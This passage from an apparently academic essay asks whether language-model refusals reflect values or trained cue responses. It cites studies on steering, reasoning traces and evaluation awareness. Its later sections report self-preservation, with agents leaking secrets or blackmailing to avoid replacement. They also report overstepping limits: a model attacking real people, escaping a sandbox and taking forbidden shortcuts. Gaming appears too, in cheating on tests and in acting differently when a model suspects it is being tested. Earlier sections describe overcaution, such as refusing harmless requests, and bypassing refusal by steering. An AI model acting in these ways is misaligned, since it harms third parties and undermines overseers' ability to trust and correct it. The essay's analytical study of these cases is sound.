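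The overlap was uneven. A classifier trained only on safety refusals and their acceptable versions separated knowledge refusals from their acceptable versions with 81% to 86% accuracy. A classifier trained on knowledge refusals and tested on safety refusals was only 58% to 63% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

Steering along either direction generally raised refusal rates on acceptable requests, though only slightly in Gemma. In the steered examples, the knowledge-specific part led the model to cite missing information, while the safety-specific part led it to cite safety concerns. A signal distinguishing the two reasons became strong only in the final layers. Son and colleagues therefore describe refusal as "commit-then-specify", meaning that the model first commits to refusing and later specifies why.

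If this is right, the reason a model gives may be determined after the refusal. The late separation also appeared when Son and colleagues took the knowledge-specific direction from layers other than the last. However, the analysis tracked only this kind of signal. Earlier layers could represent the grounds for refusal in other ways, since a classifier could already distinguish categories of harm at block 0 of Qwen2.5-7B. The shared direction shows that part of the refusal mechanism isn't specific to harm. If a model has a value against causing harm, the evidence for it must come from what activates this mechanism.

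### Wording, neurons and noise

The wording of a refusal can change without changing the decision to refuse. Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, identified about 50 neurons, 0.014% of the total, that control the refusal template. When they disabled these neurons, the format changed in 80% of responses to 520 harmful prompts, but only three responses complied, all with disclaimers. This agrees with the samples at T = 2, where Qwen2.5-7B often refused without the stock phrase.

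The structure of this mechanism differs between model families. In a Qwen model, disabling the neurons reduced the gap between refusal-token and compliance-token scores by 61%. The same kind of intervention had no effect on the gap in Gemma.

Greedy decoding can hide a reduction of that size. If a log-odds gap of 6 shrank by 61%, the model would still refuse under greedy decoding, but its refusal rate at T = 1 would fall from 99.75% to 91%. The single-direction study and Yeo and colleagues used only greedy decoding, so they could have missed such changes.

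Adding random noise to activations is a less selective intervention. Shahani and colleagues reported in May 2025 that it raised harmful outputs by up to 27%, while the models' reasoning held up. Unlike a higher temperature, the noise disturbs the computation that produces the scores. A refusal that is stable across temperatures can therefore still fail under noise.

Random disturbances should cause some increase in harmful outputs whatever refusal rests on, because a model that already refuses nearly every harmful request has little room to refuse more. The comparison with reasoning is more informative because it suggests that refusal was less robust than other abilities. But a model can sometimes correct an error partway through a chain of reasoning, whereas a model whose refusal is shallow has only a few tokens in which to recover. The difference may therefore reflect the form of the two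 tasks more than whether the model holds a value.

### What a compact mechanism implies

The steering results make refusal seem like a separate mechanism that training added to a model that would otherwise comply. Steering along one direction can make a model refuse to discuss yoga, and suppressing that direction leaves most of the model's abilities intact. If concern about harm shaped the model's behavior more widely, one might expect the steered model to still give warnings or hold back the worst details. In an example from the single-direction study, a steered Llama model instead wrote a lurid article falsely accusing a US president of heroin addiction.

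That example is weaker than it looks. If the suppressed direction represents harm, the intervention removed information the model would need to act on any concern about harm. Similarly, a person with good values may pass a guest a bottle of poison if she doesn't know what it contains.

It is also unsurprising that a simple mechanism controls a yes-or-no choice. In the final layer, apart from a last rescaling, the score of each token is the product of a weight vector w and the activations h. The gap between two opening tokens is therefore

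g = (w_Sorry − w_Sure)·h

Moving h along the vector w_Sorry − w_Sure always increases this gap. The same mathematics applies to "4" and "5" as answers to "What is two plus two?", but this does not imply that the model cannot add. Liu and colleagues note in their work on neurons that every behavior defined by two sets of tokens has such a direction.

One direction taken from an intermediate layer works across many different requests, which doesn't follow from this mathematics alone. But a value could also act through a common final mechanism, and bypassing refusal through that mechanism doesn't show what determines which requests the model refuses.

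The refusal mechanism seems to respond both to harm and to words associated with it. Yeo and colleagues found that harm features drive refusal features. In the tests that changed single words, internal activations also separated harmless uses of "kill" from harmful ones. But adding an irrelevant harm-related word made models refuse much more often.

### Steering at restored entropy

None of these studies combined steering with restored entropy, and it is unclear whether anyone has. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* observed features at temperatures up to 3 but did not steer the model. Combining the two methods could distinguish uniform sharpening from tilting where a temperature sweep cannot.

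Consider again the two invented assistants, one sharpened (g_base = 2, κ = 2.5) and the other tilted (g_base = −1, s = 7). Suppose that each unit of steering lowers the base model's gap by 1, and that sharpening multiplies the effect of steering along with everything else. With u units of steering, the refusal rate is

P(refuse) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(κ(g_base − u) + s)/T))

| | Assistant, no steering, T = 1 | Assistant, u = 4, T = 1 | Assistant, u = 4, T = 2.5 | Base model, u = 4, T = 1 |
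|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpened | 99.3% | 0.7% | 11.9% | 11.9% |
| Tilted | 99.75% | 88.1% | 69.0% | 0.7% |

Steering distinguishes the sharpened assistant from the tilted one because sharpening does not change the amount of steering that makes refusing and complying equally likely. That amount is 2 units in both the sharpened assistant and its base model, and 6 in the tilted assistant. Sampling at T = 2.5 restores the entropy lost to sharpening, and the sharpened assistant then also matches its base model's refusal rate at every steering strength.

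Real networks will follow this formula only approximately, because strong steering can have uneven effects and make the text incoherent. The comparison also requires a direction that works in both the base model and the assistant. Such a direction plausibly exists, since features learned from base models worked in the chat models that Yeo and colleagues studied. Even a clear result would show only how much of the refusal came from tilting, because a trained response pattern and a value-based refusal could have the same curve.

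## Whether refusals depend on reasons

If a model's refusals are based on values, it should stop refusing when a request is no longer harmful. It should also refuse kinds of harm that its training never covered, and harmful tasks that it would carry out through software tools. Some experiments from 2025 and 2026 test these predictions, though many are small or measure behavior other than refusal.

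### The same request with another purpose

The most direct test keeps the request fixed and changes its stated purpose. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) includes a small exploratory test of this kind with 24 requests, such as how to get into a locked iPhone. Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 33% when the user gave a harmless purpose (a forgotten passcode), 62% when the user gave none, and 71% when the purpose was harmful (reading an ex-partner's messages).

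So the purpose mattered, but the model still refused 8 of the 24 requests when it should have helped, and didn't refuse 7 when it should have. The contexts also differ in vocabulary, so a reaction to words such as "ex" could explain part of the effect. Contexts such as "it's my phone, not my ex's" and "it's my ex's phone, not mine" would make a better comparison because they use nearly the same words.

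As with changes of a single word, an effect of this size would be hard to see on plainly harmful requests. The log-odds of the average refusal rate differed by about 1.6 between the harmless and harmful purposes. If a harmless purpose reduced a gap of 6 to 4.4, the refusal rate would fall only from 99.75% to 98.8% at T = 1, but from 95.3% to 90.0% at T = 2. A higher temperature could therefore help detect whether a steady refusal responds to reasons, provided the experimenter also varies the reasons.

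Jordan took 265 refused requests for something usable, such as instructions, code or a text to send, and rewrote them as requests for an explanation of the same topic. The models then complied every time with 263 of them. Internalized values could produce this result, since an explanation is usually less useful for causing harm. But the rewriting also changed the form of the requests, so a model that had learned to refuse "how to" questions would have behaved the same way.

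Jordan's main experiment, which used 60 questions about which institution of a given kind deserves criticism, is less favorable to the value-based explanation. Claude Opus 5 complied 29.3% of the time when asked directly and 65.8% of the time right after refusing a more extreme version of the question. Gemini 3.1 Pro's compliance fell from 24.7% to 1.7%. One could defend Gemini's caution by arguing that the extreme request revealed something about the user, but that would make Opus 5's greater willingness harder to defend.

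Asking an ordinary factual question about the same kind of institution first also lowered compliance in all nine models, by an average of 17.8 percentage points. Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance fell from 29.8% to 0.3%. There is no obvious reason why answering a neutral question should make the next answer more harmful. Some of the lost compliance may have turned into partial answers, which Jordan didn't count as compliance, but the models' willingness to answer still depended heavily on something other than the content of the request.

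### Tasks in which the model acts

A value against causing harm should also govern a model acting as an agent that can send email or run programs. Refusals are harder to count in this setting. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) counts a reply as a refusal only if the model declines because the action is harmful or disallowed. A reply that merely mentions a missing tool doesn't count, since the model might have acted if it had the tool.

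A model's judgment of harm can fail to control its actions. The clearest evidence comes from a security incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. During a test of hacking ability in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

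The model must have had some grasp of the harm to give that answer, so it could have treated the harm as a reason to refuse, but it often went ahead anyway. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies. The test was unusually hard because the task itself called for attacks, but the outcome could not have been predicted from chat refusals that are steady at every temperature.

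In another AISI experiment, researchers had models try to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach. A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, refused in 64% of the runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. Models refuse plainly harmful chat requests much more often, almost every time. The model may have refused consistently in some scenarios and never in others, and escaping at a researcher's request is arguably not very harmful.

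### Refusal in written reasoning

Reasoning models write a chain of thought, or reasoning trace, before they answer. If the answer depends on the trace, and the trace weighs the reasons for refusing, reading the trace might show what the refusal depends on. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) tested whether the answer depends on the trace. They used four open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters and 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts from five public test sets. Each model wrote five traces per prompt and then five answers per trace, at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. A judge model scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance).

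This design separates two sources of variation. If x is the prompt, z the trace and s the score, then

Var(s | x) = Var_z(E[s | x, z]) + E_z[Var(s | x, z)]

The first term on the right is variation between traces, and the second is variation between answers that follow the same trace. Yamaguchi and colleagues compared the standard deviation over all 25 answers to a prompt with the standard deviation over the five answers from each trace. On average, fixing the trace reduced the standard deviation substantially in all four models. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B it fell to 0.003, so the trace almost completely determined whether the model refused. But that model refused so often that its answers varied little to begin with.

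The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of the trace, because five answers tend to have a smaller standard deviation than 25, all else equal. If a model refused a prompt 95% of the time whatever the trace, the expected standard deviation would be about 0.18 over 25 answers and 0.09 over five. But the difference in sample size cannot explain the prompts on which the 25 answers split about evenly while the answers from each trace all agreed. If the trace had no influence, the chance of this would be about one in a million per prompt.

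Yamaguchi and colleagues then took 32 prompts of this kind for each of two models, cut the traces off after each sentence, and had the model finish ten times from each cut. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome settled gradually over the trace. In a Llama model that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence often settled the outcome.

One of these prompts asked for help with identity theft. When the trace began with "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft", the Llama model's score averaged 0.00 over 15 continuations. When it began with "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft", the average was 0.98. The same two openings gave averages of 0.13 and 1.00 in a Qwen model that had learned from the same teacher.

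Neither opening contains a reason for or against helping, and the request was the same both times. These refusals look like a trained response to a cue, which in this case is whether the trace presents the question as someone else's request or as the model's own project. They also show another way for temperature to affect refusal. A reasoning model samples its trace before its answer, so the refusal rate is an average over traces:

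P(refuse | x) = Σ_z P(z | x)·P(refuse | x, z)

Raising the temperature can change both the reasoning traces the model writes and how it answers after each one. If every trace led to refusal, the refusal rate would stay the same no matter how much the traces varied.

Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that the trace causally influences refusal. This seems right for the trace as a whole, since they held its text fixed and sampled new answers. But this doesn't show that the reasons in the trace affect the refusal. In their example from GPT-OSS-20B, the model identifies the part of a safety policy that a request violates and then writes that it must refuse. That last statement might be enough to determine the answer by itself. An experimenter could test this by replacing the cited reason with an irrelevant one, or by deleting the conclusion and leaving the reason.

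Two findings about newer models give further reason for caution. Mythos 5 wrote invalid justifications for its attacks, so a reason in a trace can be an excuse. A trace can also leave out reasoning that matters. The report by 凤凰网科技 describes AISI tests in which GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was on problems that would take such a student about six minutes.

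### Training on refusals and training on reasons

The same example refusals may fit a concern about harm, obedience to a company's rules, or a reaction to certain topics, so they don't determine what a model learns from them. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, demonstrate this ambiguity with a deliberately trivial subject, preferences about cheese. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on documents that explained a set of these preferences, citing affordability for one copy and attachment to American culture for the other. They then fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations about cheese.

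The first model went on to prefer affordable options in art, transportation and fashion, while the second endorsed more pro-American positions on economics and culture. Both models would probably have given the same steady answers to questions about cheese in a temperature sweep. They differed only on subjects that the fine-tuning had left out.

In 2024, OpenAI tried to add reasons to refusal training with a method called deliberative alignment. The model first imitates examples that recall written safety policies and reason about them in the chain of thought. Reinforcement learning then rewards answers that a judge model scores highly. GPT-OSS-20B was trained this way, which may be why its refusals formed more gradually than the Llama model's, though the two models also differ in size.

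Li and colleagues compared the first stage of this method with their own, which teaches a model the content and reasons of a specification before any fine-tuning. In their test, the model works as a company's email agent, discovers that the company may replace it, and can leak secrets or endanger an employee to prevent this. The fine-tuning consisted only of short conversations. The table gives the share of runs in which the model took a harmful action:

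| Model | Before either method | Fine-tuning with written reasoning | Reasons first, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

This is a large improvement in a setting quite unlike the training conversations. But the documents discussed self-preservation at length, so the harm was not new to the model. The comparison also leaves out deliberative alignment's reinforcement learning. With enough examples, fine-tuning with written reasoning did about as well on Qwen3-32B.

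To test whether explanations matter or only the amount of detail, Li and colleagues compared five bare rules with the same rules plus explanations, and with the same rules plus many subrules. Both additions reduced harmful actions, but explanations did more than subrules to prevent models from reinterpreting their safety rules to justify doing harm. Qwen2.5-32B did this in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations.

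*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, reports a similar difference. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved badly in 22% of runs across three tests that tempted it to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting very similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

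Conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice worked as well as the largest set of temptation examples, with about one twenty-eighth of the text. The effect depended mostly on a last step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's written principles; without it, the rate was 19%. The rewritten responses were probably better in several ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of giving reasons.

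Kutasov and colleagues also describe a model whose training targeted a test directly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which trained on artificial temptations, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Its near-perfect behavior on a familiar test was a poor guide to its behavior elsewhere, and the same may be true of steady refusals. Sonnet 4 also sabotaged cancer research more often when the scenario didn't call the AI Claude.

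Of these training comparisons, only *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) measures refusal itself. It separates the statement that the model can't help from the explanation of why, which a typical training response combines. Models trained on the explanations alone answered more of the harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. One model trained on responses specific to each request complied with 1% to 3% of requests in two harmful sets and 75% to 77% in two harmless sets. These results would be expected if a stock sentence teaches a general tendency to refuse, while an explanation ties the refusal to details of the request.

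Training can also affect behavior on subjects it didn't cover. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of an OpenAI model's reinforcement learning data with conversations in which the model was rewarded for traits such as honesty and caution about risk. The model did better than an otherwise similar one on 44 of 53 independent tests, by an average of 9.1 percentage points, and significantly worse on three.

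In a stricter version, the new conversations all concerned health. The resulting model improved on 17 of 19 tests outside health. On programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, its score for not cheating rose from 13.6% to 40.0%. A habit specific to medical conversations is very unlikely to explain these gains. But the OpenAI models' scores on different alignment tests correlate only weakly (0.107 on average), so it would be premature to attribute the improvement to a single underlying value.

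None of these tests measures whether a model refuses a kind of harm that was left out of its refusal training, and no published experiment seems to have tested this directly. Ordinary harms would be hard to use because pretraining text mentions nearly all of them. An experimenter could instead invent a harm, much as the informal experiment with a grass-worshipping religion used invented moral rules. For example, training documents could describe a fictional compound that is poisonous when heated. The experimenter would then test whether the model refuses to help someone heat it in a crowded room, and whether it helps after another document reports an antidote.

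OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* bases the guidance on five values, including harm minimization and faithfulness to human intent. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), the company acknowledges that its current models don't fully follow the new version and is exploring training methods that would help them internalize the principles. OpenAI is describing what it hopes to achieve, so this isn't evidence about what its models' refusals depend on now.

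### Models that recognize a test

All of these results come from tests, and recent models often suspect they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to oversee models are weakening. According to 凤凰网科技, in 96% of runs of one of the institute's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

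A model that refuses because it recognizes a safety test would have a flat temperature curve, since temperature doesn't change the prompt. Recognition can also distort a comparison of reasons. Suppose a model has a gap of 2 on the harmful version of a request and −2 on the harmless version, so it refuses them 88% and 12% of the time. If recognizing a safety test adds 4 to both gaps, the refusal rates rise to 99.75% and 88%. The model then looks steadier on the harmful request and much less responsive to the reason, although the difference between the gaps is still 4. Recognizing a test for excessive refusal could instead lower both gaps.

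The 96% figure doesn't measure how often suspicion changed what the model did. Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2 come closer to measuring this. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that readings of the model's internal states connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changes behavior, or in which direction.

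Two experiments measured the effect directly, though neither concerned refusal. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick and tentative one, in which Claude Fable 5.2 took forbidden shortcuts on a task in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% after peralice added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. For the earlier Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%.

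Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found no significant change in behavior when they told agents only that an evaluation was under way. When they told agents what the evaluation was for, behavior changed substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was right or wrong. Peralice's added line mentioned both a benchmark and what it measures, so the two results may be compatible.

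Hsu and Arnesen also compared decisions in tests with similar decisions in real use, and all six models did worse in the tests. So test awareness doesn't always make a model look safer than it is. The same comparison would be valuable for refusal, particularly with pairs of requests that differ only in the reason for refusing.

### What each explanation predicts

The next table sets out what each explanation predicts for the assistant's refusals if it were the whole explanation.

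| Test | Uniform sharpening | Trained response pattern | Value-based refusal | Has anyone run it on refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary temperature sweep | Flat if the final gap is large | Flat if the final gap is large | Flat if the final gap is large | Yes, mostly on small open models |
| Matched entropy | Refusal returns to the base model's rate | Refusal stays above the base model's rate | Refusal stays above the base model's rate | No; tests up to T = 2 had no base models for comparison |
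| Rewording | Each wording keeps the base model's preference, more strongly | Refusal weakens on unfamiliar wordings | Refusal persists while the harm is the same | Yes, but not with repeated sampling at several temperatures |
| Steering | The balance point is the same as in the base model | The balance point moves; cues matter more than harm | The balance point moves; refusal weakens without a representation of harm | In part; not at restored entropy |
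| Changed reasons | Refusal follows reasons only as far as the base model does | Refusal changes when familiar cues change | Refusal stops when the harm goes and starts when it appears | In part; the direct tests are small |

The balance point is the amount of steering that makes refusing and complying equally likely. The predictions for matched entropy and steering assume that sharpening acts on tokens and that training made refusal more likely than in the base model. If a base model already refused for good reasons, sharpening alone could produce an assistant that refuses because of its values, and matching the entropy would not reveal the difference.

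The only tests that can separate a trained pattern from a value are rewording the request, changing the reasons and using the finer kinds of steering. Results so far are mixed. Models respond to harm and to stated purposes, but also to added keywords, a preceding factual question, the opening words of a trace and the name of the AI in a story.

One could object that a rich enough response pattern would pass all five tests. We think such a pattern would be a value in the behavioral sense if it held across all relevant situations. But a finite set of tests can't establish that it does, especially if training covered similar cases. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have passed a test for blackmail while still misbehaving elsewhere.

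Some people will still think a value must involve more than behavior, and will ask whether the model responds to harm itself or to something that usually accompanies it. A model that responds to harm would behave differently from one that responds to its usual signs when harm appears without those signs, or the signs appear without harm. Testing such cases, like the invented poison and its antidote, is more informative than sampling responses to a familiar request another thousand times.
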